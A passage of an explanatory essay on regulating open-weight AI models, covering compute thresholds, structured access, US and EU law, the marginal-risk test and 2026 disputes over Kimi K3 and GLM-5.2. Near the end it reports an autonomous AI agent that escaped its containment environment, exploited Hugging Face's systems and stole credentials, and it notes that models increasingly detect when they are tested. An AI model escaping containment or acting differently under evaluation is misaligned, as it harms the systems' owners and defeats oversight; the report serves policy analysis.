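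If a developer publishes a model and learns a year later that it helps people make pathogens, the developer has no way to withdraw it. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that rules had to apply before release. They also thought that regulating AI only in sensitive places such as power stations would leave a gap, because a criminal could download a model and use it elsewhere without seeking a regulator's approval.

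*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* accepts that open release had so far done more good than harm, and does not claim that any model of 2023 was too risky to publish. It argues that some models could soon become too risky, and that companies might not respond well if that happened. For instance, a company that chooses its own outside assessors may pick friendly ones.

### Which models a rule would cover

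A regulator needs to know which models a rule covers, preferably before a company spends heavily on training one, but nobody can measure a model's abilities before it exists. Anderljung and colleagues therefore suggested starting with the amount of computing used in training. Their example was 10²⁶ operations (individual additions and multiplications), which would have cost about $100 million or more in 2023. Such a threshold is simple and objective, and a company that can afford to cross it can usually afford to follow the rules. Academics and small companies would know that they were exempt.

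They also saw that the threshold would become outdated, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount of computing. Suppose the computing needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, a developer could reach that ability with an eighth of the original amount, or 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, and the rule would no longer apply. Anderljung and colleagues proposed lowering the threshold by a formula based on how well new models do in standard tests. They also noticed that somebody could get around the rule by downloading a model from just below the threshold and training it further. To prevent this, they suggested some minimal rules for publishing models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth as much computing as the threshold, which would have covered many more developers.

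*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* bases the decision to restrict a model on a risk assessment. Before publishing a highly capable model, the developer would have to find out what people could do with it after removing its safeguards and fine-tuning it for harm, so the testers would need to be able to fine-tune it themselves. This measures the danger more directly than counting training operations does, but the result is available only after training, and a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe.

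Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, ask whether a restriction would prevent more harm than it costs in lost benefits. They multiply four ratios:

1. the number of misuses, divided by the number of legitimate uses;
2. the average harm of a misuse, divided by the average benefit of a legitimate use;
3. the share of misuses that the restriction catches, divided by the share of legitimate uses it catches by mistake;
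4. how much it reduces the harm of the misuses it catches, divided by how much it reduces the benefit of the legitimate uses it catches.

If the result is above 1, the restriction does more good than harm. In an invented example, there is one misuse for every 1,000 legitimate uses, and the average misuse does 200 times as much harm as the average legitimate use does good, so the first two ratios multiply to 0.2. Shutting the model down blocks all misuse and all legitimate use, which makes the third ratio 1. The result stays at 0.2, meaning the shutdown does five times as much harm as good. A filter that blocks 90% of misuses and 3% of legitimate uses has a result of 0.2 × 30, or 6, so it does six times as much good as harm. If each misuse were ten times as harmful, the result for the shutdown would be 2, and even the shutdown would be worthwhile.

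This is a good argument for structured access over a complete ban, because an API lets the developer restrict some requests and allow the rest. But nobody has reliable numbers to put into the formula for a real model, so it is mainly useful for showing what people disagree about.

Anderljung and Hazell regard restrictions on an AI system's abilities as a blunt tool. Societies mostly deal with crime by limiting the damage and punishing the culprit. They see a stronger case for restrictions when those later measures work badly, the possible harm is very large, or the restriction hardly affects legitimate users. Chemical weapons are their clearest example. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a drug-discovery program that normally avoids toxic molecules, and set it to look for them instead. Running on a 2015 MacBook, it listed more than 40,000 within hours, some predicted to be deadlier than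 the nerve agent VX.

Anderljung and Hazell suggest putting such programs behind an API that blocks very toxic results, keeps a log, and lets approved researchers look for antidotes. This wouldn't stop everyone, since MegaSyn's developers had built it from public data and software. Anderljung and Hazell thought controls on chemical ingredients and checks by companies that make molecules to order probably mattered even more. A later version of the paper, by Anderljung, Hazell and von Knebel (2025), adds the example of screening orders for synthetic DNA.

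The MegaSyn case is also a problem for compute thresholds, because no plausible threshold would cover a program that runs on an old laptop. *Frontier AI Regulation* deliberately leaves out such specialised systems and says narrower laws should deal with them.

### What developers would have to do, and who would decide

Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to assess each frontier model for dangerous abilities, let outside experts test it, and repeat a lighter assessment regularly after release, perhaps every three months. The result would determine how they could release it:

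- **No severe risk, even allowing for later improvements:** no extra limits under these rules.
- **No severe risk found, but real uncertainty:** close monitoring and limits on passing the weights to high-risk recipients. If no clear evidence of danger appears after, say, 12 months, the extra limits could end.
- **Severe risks, but some safe uses:** identity checks on customers, limits on fine-tuning, bans on some applications, and strict monitoring.
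- **Severe risks that safeguards can't reliably control:** no deployment. The developer should protect the model from thieves and consider deleting it.

For a model with severe risks but some safe uses, this would turn structured access from a business decision into a legal duty. OpenAI had already used most of these controls for GPT-3.

Experts from industry, universities and civil society would write the detailed standards. To enforce them, a government could let a supervisory authority fine companies, or require a licence to release a frontier model widely. It might also require a licence to develop one, since thieves can steal a model before its release. The US already regulates experimental aircraft and the possession of dangerous pathogens at this early stage. But Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where lighter measures would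 not be enough, and could be excessive for the models of 2023. They also warned that licensing might concentrate power in the licensed companies and that industry might capture the regulator. Several of them worked for companies that would have been among the first to get a licence.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* does not choose between licences, other regulation and liability, which lets victims sue the developer. Liability is more flexible and usually less of a burden. But a court can act only after the harm, and may struggle to hold a developer responsible for what a criminal did with a published model. Only regulation can prevent a release, which matters when nobody can undo it. Anderljung and Hazell don't propose a particular authority, and offer their framework to companies, legislators, regulators and social media platforms.

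### What could stay open

None of these proposals would have closed most models. *Frontier AI Regulation* calls open release an important public good and would exempt most developers from its proposed rules. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* says that some models will be too risky to publish "at least initially", but may become safe to publish as society's defences improve. On this view, restriction delays release, as it did with GPT-2.

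The papers are less clear about how the delay would end. The 12 months in *Frontier AI Regulation* apply only to models in which nobody has found a severe risk. For more dangerous models, neither paper specifies which defences must be ready or who would confirm that they are, so a company with a commercial reason to keep its model closed could wait indefinitely.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* suggests ways to share the benefits in the meantime. A developer could send weights to vetted partners and put a unique fingerprint in each copy. Such a fingerprint might have identified whoever leaked LLaMA. The paper also notes that people can benefit from a system without using it. If a few trusted laboratories run a drug-discovery model, patients everywhere can still get the medicines.

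### The nonproliferation strategy of March 2025

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, went further than anyone above. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They compare advanced AI to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and want states to keep its most dangerous abilities away from terrorists and small hostile states. Their plan has three layers:

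- **Chips.** Governments would track advanced AI chips as they track enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer, inspectors would check that the chips were where the owner said, and chips could disable themselves if somebody moved them to a forbidden country.
- **Weights.** Companies would protect their weights well enough to stop terrorists and employees who want to publish them for ideological reasons. States would also agree to ban the release of weights above certain levels of ability, for example those of a model as capable as an expert virologist.
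- **Users.** Companies would check their customers' identities before offering dangerous abilities. A virologist with a legitimate need could get them, and someone with a new anonymous account could not. Governments would test the safeguards, partly because much of the relevant knowledge about weapons is secret.

The ban on releasing weights depends on what a model can do, so it would not become outdated as a compute threshold does. Models below the capability threshold could remain open. The strategy is less strict than *Frontier AI Regulation* on licensing, which Hendrycks and colleagues doubt would work because good safety practice can change every year and most agencies lack the expertise to keep up. They would instead presume a developer partly responsible if somebody used its model to cause grave harm.

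The comparison with uranium has limits. A bomb always needs roughly the same amount of uranium, while the number of chips needed for a given AI ability falls as algorithms improve. Running a finished model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Chip controls would therefore do little to stop a group that had downloaded dangerous weights, so most of the protection would have to come from the ban on publishing them.

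That ban would need China's agreement, since Chinese companies publish some of the best open models. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals have cooperated out of self-interest before, as when the US helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical weapons materials after the Soviet Union collapsed. But both governments already wanted to keep those materials from others, whereas China's AI companies choose to publish their weights and gain users by doing so.

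Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and that it gives governments time to protect infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, soon argued that nonproliferation was altogether the wrong approach to misuse.

### What governments did

| Proposal | What it required or would have required | Outcome |
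|---|---|---|
| US licensing proposals, 2023 | A federal licence for the most capable general-purpose models | Congress passed no such law |
| US executive order, October 2023 | Reports to the government on training, security and test results for models above 10²⁶ operations | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| NTIA report, July 2024 | Government monitoring of open-weight models, with restrictions only if later evidence justified them | No restrictions followed |
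| California's SB 1047, 2024 | Safety plans, testing and a means of shutdown for the largest models; liability for severe harm | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Risk assessment, testing, incident reports and security for models with "systemic risk", open or closed | In force; these duties began in August 2025 |
| US export rule, January 2025 | A licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models | The Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025 |
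| US AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Federal support for open-weight models | Became the administration's policy |

Licensing had prominent supporters in 2023. At a Senate hearing that May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency to license models above a certain level of ability. Anderljung and colleagues quote Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, calling for a licensing system that would stop people from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability. They also cite an April survey in which 70% of Americans supported government approval of certain AI systems before release. In September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework with an independent licensing body, but it did not become law.

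President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required much less. Developers of the largest models had to tell the government what they were training, how they protected the weights and the results of their safety tests, but they could still publish the weights. The order asked NTIA to study the risks and benefits of open models and recommend a policy.

### NTIA's case for waiting

In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA considered requiring staged release or structured access. Under structured access, the government would set rules for who could run a model, fine-tune it or build it into a product. NTIA decided against imposing either at that time because it found too little evidence that the marginal risk of open weights, meaning the risk they add beyond existing tools, was high enough to justify restrictions.

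NTIA thought restrictions would make AI systems harder to study, could drive investment abroad, and would achieve little if other countries let their companies publish equally good models. Some respondents to its consultation argued that publishing weights is speech protected by the US Constitution, as some courts have found for software code. Some of the harm already happening came from models far below the size that the executive order covered, which people were using to make sexual images of children and of non-consenting adults.

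But NTIA did not rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government choose specific risks, decide what to measure for each, and fix in advance the level at which it would consider acting. Closed models would serve as an early warning, because open models tend to reach the same abilities later. NTIA calls this gap the "policymaking runway". Restricting open weights works best during it, since afterwards the ability is already publicly available.

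One objection to waiting for evidence is that evidence of harm from a published model arrives too late to prevent its publication. The government could address this by studying the danger in a closed model first. However, NTIA admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor many of these risks and respond to them.

### SB 1047 and its veto

California came closest to passing a strict law in the US. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. It also covered companies that spent at least $10 million modifying somebody else's model, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. The Hill reported that developers would have had to test models for safety before release and could have been liable for severe harm. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms" such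 as cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction, according to Gluck (2024) in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*.

The bill did not ban open weights. Its shutdown requirement would have covered only models under the developer's direct control, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), so developers would not have had to recall downloaded copies. But the original developer would still have had to take reasonable care over copies that other people modified cheaply. This gave a company thinking of publishing its largest model a strong reason to keep it behind an API.

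The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting.

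The point about small models is sound, and MegaSyn is a good example. But it is a reason to add rules for dangerous small models, and hardly one to leave large models without any. His preference for judging AI by its setting also has a problem that *Frontier AI Regulation* had raised a year earlier. A developer that publishes the weights of a general-purpose model doesn't know what settings people will use it in.

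Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a state AI law might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. A year later he signed a milder bill by Wiener, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents but lets them decide whether to publish their models' weights.

### The EU's rules for open models with systemic risk

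The EU's AI Act goes further than any American law of the period. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American proposals. The European Commission can change this figure and add smaller models to the category because of their abilities or number of users.

The EU AI Act exempts developers of open models from some of its technical documentation requirements, unless the model has systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack, whether or not the weights are public. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, enough to count as a systemic-risk model under the Act but too few to meet the American thresholds.

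The Act does not forbid a company to publish the weights of such a model, but the company must reduce the risks, and it loses most of its means of doing so once it publishes. If it assesses the model honestly and finds a severe danger, keeping the weights private may be the only way to comply. The Act could therefore lead to structured access in some cases without making it the rule. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, though such an order doesn't affect copies already downloaded.

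### The export rule and the turn towards open weights

In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule on exporting AI chips that also covered model weights. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to most other countries. Published weights were exempt because the Commerce Department judged that their benefits still outweighed their risks. As a result, a developer might have needed a licence to put its weights in a secure data centre abroad, but not to publish the same weights openly.

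The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. Controls on an ageing model would therefore end once people could download a better one, since restricting it would then serve little purpose. The exemption also meant that a single open release by any company in the world could end the controls on many closed models.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. It said the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with countries that faced limits on buying chips. In its AI Action Plan, published in July, the administration encouraged open-weight models. It argued that start-ups, researchers and organisations with sensitive data benefit from running models themselves, and that American open models could become the standard in business and research worldwide.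 It left the choice between open and closed release to developers, but asked government experts to test leading models for national security risks.

### Why structured access did not become the legal default

Some of the reasons were political. Congress passed no general law on frontier models, and Legal Dive reported that Wiener, responding to the veto, blamed its "continuing paralysis" over technology. Biden had acted by executive order, so his successor was able to cancel the policy on his first day in office. Companies also became less keen on regulation once it took a definite form. OpenAI's chief executive had asked the Senate for licensing in May 2023, but in 2024 the company opposed SB 1047, as Gluck notes. It said such rules should come from the federal government, but the federal government was not close to passing any.

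Competition with China also changed the debate. In 2023 Matheny worried that open American models would help competitors. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, American officials began to worry that the rest of the world would build on Chinese open models if there were no good American ones. That concern is a reason to want American models to be popular, but it has no bearing on whether a particular model is safe to publish.

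The proposals' own weaknesses also contributed to their failure. Compute thresholds became outdated even faster than their supporters had feared. In 2024 NTIA pointed out that Meta's new Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights beat the older Llama 2 with 70 billion on several tests, although only the older model was large enough to meet the executive order's definition. R1 is a more striking example. DeepSeek built it on its v3 model, which uses 37 billion weights at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion word fragments. A common rule of thumb of six operations per active weight for each fragment puts v3's training at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. Nobody showed that R1 posed a severe danger, but a rule that excludes a rival to OpenAI's o1 can't be relied on to cover a dangerous model.

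A threshold based on tested ability would avoid this problem, but in 2023 Anderljung and colleagues admitted that there was no robust set of tests for dangerous abilities. They also admitted that their own definition of a frontier model was too vague for a law. Legislators therefore had to choose between a clear number that measured the wrong thing and an ability standard that was hard to apply.

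The EU can keep a model off its own market, and California could have regulated companies that do business there, but neither can stop a developer elsewhere from publishing weights online. A restriction in one place therefore becomes less effective as developers elsewhere catch up.

NTIA's plan to watch and then act if necessary avoids some of these difficulties, but it works only if the government acts quickly. NTIA's study took nine months from the executive order to publication, and SB 1047 took almost eight months to go from introduction to veto. Both took longer than the lag in hacking skills between closed and open-weight models that AISI measured in 2026. A government that starts writing a law when it sees a dangerous ability in a closed model is therefore likely to finish after an open model has the same ability. To act within that lag, it would need the tests, the thresholds and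 the legal power in place beforehand. Congress had provided none of these by the end of 2025.

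## Open weights: the case against restricting release

Opponents of restricting open weights think most restrictions would be wrong even if governments could enforce them. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gave the fullest academic version of their case. Its 25 authors were mostly academics, but some worked for Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or host open models. They described what people gain from downloadable models, then asked how much these models add to existing dangers.

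### What people gain from having the weights

Anyone with the weights can study a model without its developer's permission. An API hinders even researchers who only want to test how a model behaves. Companies regularly retire their closed models, after which nobody can repeat experiments on them. Safety filters also rule out some studies. One team that wanted to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech, used models without filters because most closed models would have suppressed that speech.

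Researchers who have a model's weights still don't know what data the developer trained it on. In the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), institute director James Landay calls most open-weight releases merely "open distribution". Without the training data, outsiders can see that a model has certain cultural assumptions but can't study where they came from. Landay wants developers to publish the data and code as well.

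Open weights also offer privacy. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to an AI company. Closed providers promise to keep data confidential, but Brooks points out that customers have to trust them to keep that promise.

People can also adapt an open model to their own needs. By August 2025, developers had shared over 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. Kapoor and colleagues see a political benefit in this, because more and more people get their information through AI, and the developer of a closed model alone decides what answers all its users can get. But people who can change a model's behaviour can also remove its safeguards, so developers can't offer this benefit without the main risk of open release.

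The economic argument is that a published model spares other companies the cost of training their own. Kapoor and colleagues put the cost of training the Llama 2 models at around $6 million at early 2024 prices. They also argue that a wider choice of models reduces the damage when one has a fault. They compare the risk of relying on a single model to Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in widely used processors that put a huge number of computers at risk at once. They concede that open weights do little to reduce concentration among chip makers.

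Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, raises a harder problem for the economic argument. Volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, but somebody has to pay for the expensive hardware and energy needed to train a model. If Chinese developers distil American models, as US officials allege, open models depend partly on spending by the closed-model companies they compete with.

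Open weights also protect users from governments cutting off their access. In 2026 a US Commerce Department order forced Anthropic to take Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks, according to Stanford HAI and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island*. Landay sees this as a preview of how access to closed models could become a bargaining chip in trade disputes. The Chinese company Z.ai made a similar argument for its GLM-5.2 model in *GLM-5.2 is Fully Open, Frontier Intelligence Belongs to Everyone*, objecting that a few gatekeepers could revoke access at any moment.

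### The marginal risk test

Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step test for estimating marginal risk, one kind of misuse at a time, with closed models as well as older tools as the baseline. They applied it to software that automatically finds security flaws in other programs, which a hacker could use to break into them:

1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst states who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources. In this case, the attackers could be individual hackers, small groups or states.
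2. **Assess the existing risk.** Attackers already had free tools for finding flaws, including "fuzzers", which feed a program unusual inputs until something breaks. They also had a natural advantage, since an attacker needs only one usable flaw and a defender has to deal with all of them.
3. **Assess the existing defences.** Defenders can use the same tools to find flaws first. They also add several layers of protection, and some pay outsiders to report flaws.
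4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had successfully used an open model for this purpose. Keeping models closed would not clearly have been safer, because a provider would struggle to tell an attacker from a programmer checking her own code.
5. **Ask how easily society could defend against the added risk.** Language models were already helping defenders. Researchers had used them to extend a popular fuzzer, and Google used them to explain what suspicious files do.
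6. **State the assumptions.** The analysis assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that more capable models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they reached the opposite conclusion for fake sexual images of real people. Open image models had made such images much easier to produce than Photoshop had, users could fine-tune a model to depict a particular person, and many of the models ran on a phone or laptop. It was too late to keep these models from spreading, so the researchers recommended acting against versions made specifically for this purpose and against the sites that distribute the images.

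The result for security flaws is now out of date. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, places Z.ai's open model in a similar range to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, although it was less reliable and solved none of the longest attack exercises. An open model that can carry out the early stages of an attack is well beyond what was available in 2024. Calling the marginal risk low today would require repeating the fourth and fifth steps with current models.

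### What earlier studies left out, and the reply

Kapoor and colleagues used the six steps to review seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse, and found six of the analyses incomplete. One study had shown that an open model could give accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic. But that information was already online, and two later studies found that language models did not significantly improve people's access to it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, one of the papers behind the policy proposals of 2023, warned of disinformation, phishing and attacks on infrastructure, all of which happen without open models. Email filters catch many phishing messages whether a person or a machine wrote them.

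Kapoor and colleagues said that the six studies didn't show an increase in risk, but did not say that the studies were wrong. They also thought the gaps helped explain why the debate was so heated, since researchers had studied different steps with different assumptions.

Supporters of restriction can accept the test of added risk and still object to how people use it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) agrees that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and available. But comparing a model with existing alternatives on the day of release doesn't settle how much harm will follow, because people go on to fine-tune the model and remove its protections. Testing has also become harder because leading models increasingly detect when they are being tested. The framework recommends deciding in advance which changes should trigger a new evaluation.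 It would reserve the strictest checks for an open model that surpasses the best closed ones.

A further weakness is that each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose ten successive models each make a certain attack 15% easier than the one before. No single release looks serious, but together they make the attack about four times as easy. An analyst can avoid this by also comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date, though that makes it harder to say which developer is responsible for the increase.

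Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test is not a complete method for deciding whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers that nobody has thought of. It also leaves open what to do when the evidence is thin, which is the main disagreement between the two sides. The weaker the evidence is, the more the decision depends on who has to provide it. Brooks argues that powerful open models should be legal by default and that restrictions need evidence that meets a minimum level of confidence. Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules to apply before release because nobody can undo a release.

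### The dispute of July 2026

In mid-July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, a model whose 2.8 trillion weights it planned to publish. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that the model shocked Silicon Valley by approaching the performance of the best American models at a fraction of the cost. In government tests of hacking, however, it was well behind those models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Moonshot later published the weights under a restrictive licence.

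The Trump administration made support for open weights its official policy in 2025, but a year later American officials were already considering limits. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the administration was weighing a ban on open-source models. Other reports mentioned a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models, and sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable.

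The industry responded on 24 July with a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Nvidia and Meta were among the early signatories. Google and OpenAI, which earn most of their AI revenue from closed models, signed later, over the weekend. The letter had 235 signatories by 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Anthropic was the only leading American developer that did not sign. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its business.

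The signatories asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to help start-ups and researchers pay for computing power. Their economic case was that businesses could use cheap, specialised models for most work and pay for the most capable ones only when they needed them. On safety, they made two main claims:

- **Safeguards:** Closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open models let many researchers find weaknesses and develop protections, as programmers do with open-source software.
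- **Defenders:** Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks. Open models give more defenders that ability.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weights models would protect companies such as his from competition but would do nothing about criminals, because they rarely operate as legitimate American businesses. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some areas, and give customers more control.

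He rejected both claims about safety, at least as general rules. He thought open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop, and broad access at least as likely to help attackers more than defenders. In biology, for example, a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines, had shown.

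The letter does not answer this, because its argument about defenders covers only cybersecurity. Shevlane and Dafoe had pointed out in 2020 that software is unusually easy to repair and that defence can be much harder in other fields. Amodei's example shows that evidence from cybersecurity can't justify releasing a model with dangerous skills in biology. It does not show that any current open model can help make such a weapon, and he said that testing should settle that question.

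Amodei was slightly unfair to the signatories on safeguards. They wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety, which is weaker than the claim he rejected. But their comparison with open-source software also has a problem, because most users install a repair when volunteers release one, while a criminal can keep using the old version of an open model after researchers find a way to make it safer.

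### Amodei's three alternatives

Amodei proposed three measures instead of a ban, based on two worries. He worried most that an authoritarian government might build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression, which it could do without publishing any weights. He also worried that people might misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves might not behave as intended.

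Under chip controls, the US would stop selling powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China and act against smuggling. Because more computing power generally produces more capable models and China makes relatively few advanced chips, this would slow the training of strong models, whether or not their developers planned to publish them. It would also slow the training of harmless models, and it would not affect weights already published. If Kratsios is right that Moonshot had access to restricted Nvidia chips, existing controls have not fully worked.

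**Action on distillation.** Amodei thinks large-scale distillation lets Chinese companies get to within a few months of the American frontier with fewer chips than they would otherwise need. The industry letter also accepts targeted legal measures against unlawful copying, but defends distillation as a common and legitimate technique. Critics quoted by Axios say Anthropic is badly placed to complain because it paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. In practice, it is hard to tell a customer who uses a model's answers to test a product from one who uses them to train a rival model.

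Under mandatory testing, developers would test all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. Amodei thinks testing would have to be global to work, and hopes China would agree because biological weapons threaten China too.

Testing has the widest support. In 2025 Brooks, who opposes most restrictions, suggested that governments could, if necessary, require developers to get outside evaluations before release, share the results with government institutes and justify their decision in writing. The US government's voluntary review reportedly does not yet cover open models.

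The disagreement is likely to return when a model fails a test. Amodei's statement does not specify what should happen then. The developer of a closed model could add filters, restrict who uses the model, and try again. The developer of an open model has fewer options, because users can remove most safeguards. A government that required both to pass the same test could therefore keep the most capable models closed without banning open weights as a category. Supporters of open weights could reasonably call that a ban in practice, while Amodei could reply that it would apply only to models shown to be dangerous.

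Nearly everyone in the debate has a commercial interest in it, so those interests don't help much in deciding who is right. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, notes that open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia gains when many companies train and run models, Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, and academics such as Artzi need them for research. Like a ban, Amodei's measures on chips and distillation would slow down Anthropic's competitors.

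### Hugging Face defends itself with GLM-5.2

In July, shortly before the letter appeared, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, giving supporters of open weights a real case to cite. The agent uploaded a malicious dataset, exploited weaknesses in the software that processed it, and stole login credentials. It ran on OpenAI models and had escaped from the environment meant to contain it, so keeping the models' weights closed had not prevented the attack.

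After Hugging Face's monitoring caught the intrusion, its security team first tried to reconstruct the attack with Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The logs contained real attack commands, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware and rebuilt a timeline of about 17,600 events. The stolen credentials in the logs never left the company's systems. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model vetted and ready to run locally before an attack.

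Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue concluded more broadly that defenders everywhere, "not just a few selected ones", need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones (quoted in ChinaTechNews, *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns*, 2026).

SaferAI, a safety non-profit, had tested the same model. GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI said that Delangue had overstated the benefits and that the industry should not release dangerous capabilities openly. He thinks attackers adapt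 faster than defenders, since a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

The incident is good evidence for the limited claim that safeguards on closed models can block defenders when they most need help, and that a local model avoids both the refusals and the need to send sensitive data to another company. It also undermines an assumption in the 2024 analysis of security flaws, that defenders would have better access to the best tools, because a restriction meant for attackers took those tools away from a defender.

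The case is weaker evidence for Delangue's broader conclusion. GLM-5.2 was already months behind the best closed models, so its use does not show that defenders need open models at the frontier. Hugging Face also has unusual skills and equipment. GLM-5.2 has about 753 billion weights, nearly twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, which needs about $200,000 worth of chips. Few hospitals could have set up GLM-5.2 during an attack. And a single successful defence can't show how often criminals use the same model, which we would need to know to work out whether attackers or defenders gain more.

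### Removing hacking skill from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Chinese developers of open models also began to take precautions that summer. In August, Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This was a staged release like OpenAI's in 2019, but far shorter. The stronger controls could protect Z.ai's own hosted service, but not downloaded copies.

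Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and removed cyberattack material from the model's training before publishing its weights. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, describes how Moonshot first offered the new model through its own apps and API and promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot met that deadline.

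Developers who restrict access have to work out who is asking and why. Removing a dangerous skill from the model avoids this problem, because the limit applies to every copy without any monitoring. Removal should also be harder to undo than training the model to refuse. A model that refuses still has the dangerous knowledge, which is why Lermen and colleagues could bring it out of Llama 2 cheaply. If the model never learned the skill, someone would have to teach it, which a determined group could try to do by collecting suitable examples.

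Moonshot's cut removed only 9.5 of the 57.5 percentage points that the model would otherwise have gained over the previous one, about a sixth, though it doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. The new model still made hacking much easier than Kimi K3 did. Its marginal risk looks smaller if the baseline is GLM-5.3, which was already close to American models at hacking.

Reducing the model's hacking ability further would probably have damaged its other abilities. Writing an attack draws on much the same knowledge as writing and debugging ordinary software, which is one of the main things people want from Kimi. Shevlane argued in 2022 that a developer can't publish one ability of a model and hold back another. Moonshot's result suggests that developers can partly do this, but that hacking is hard to separate from ordinary programming.

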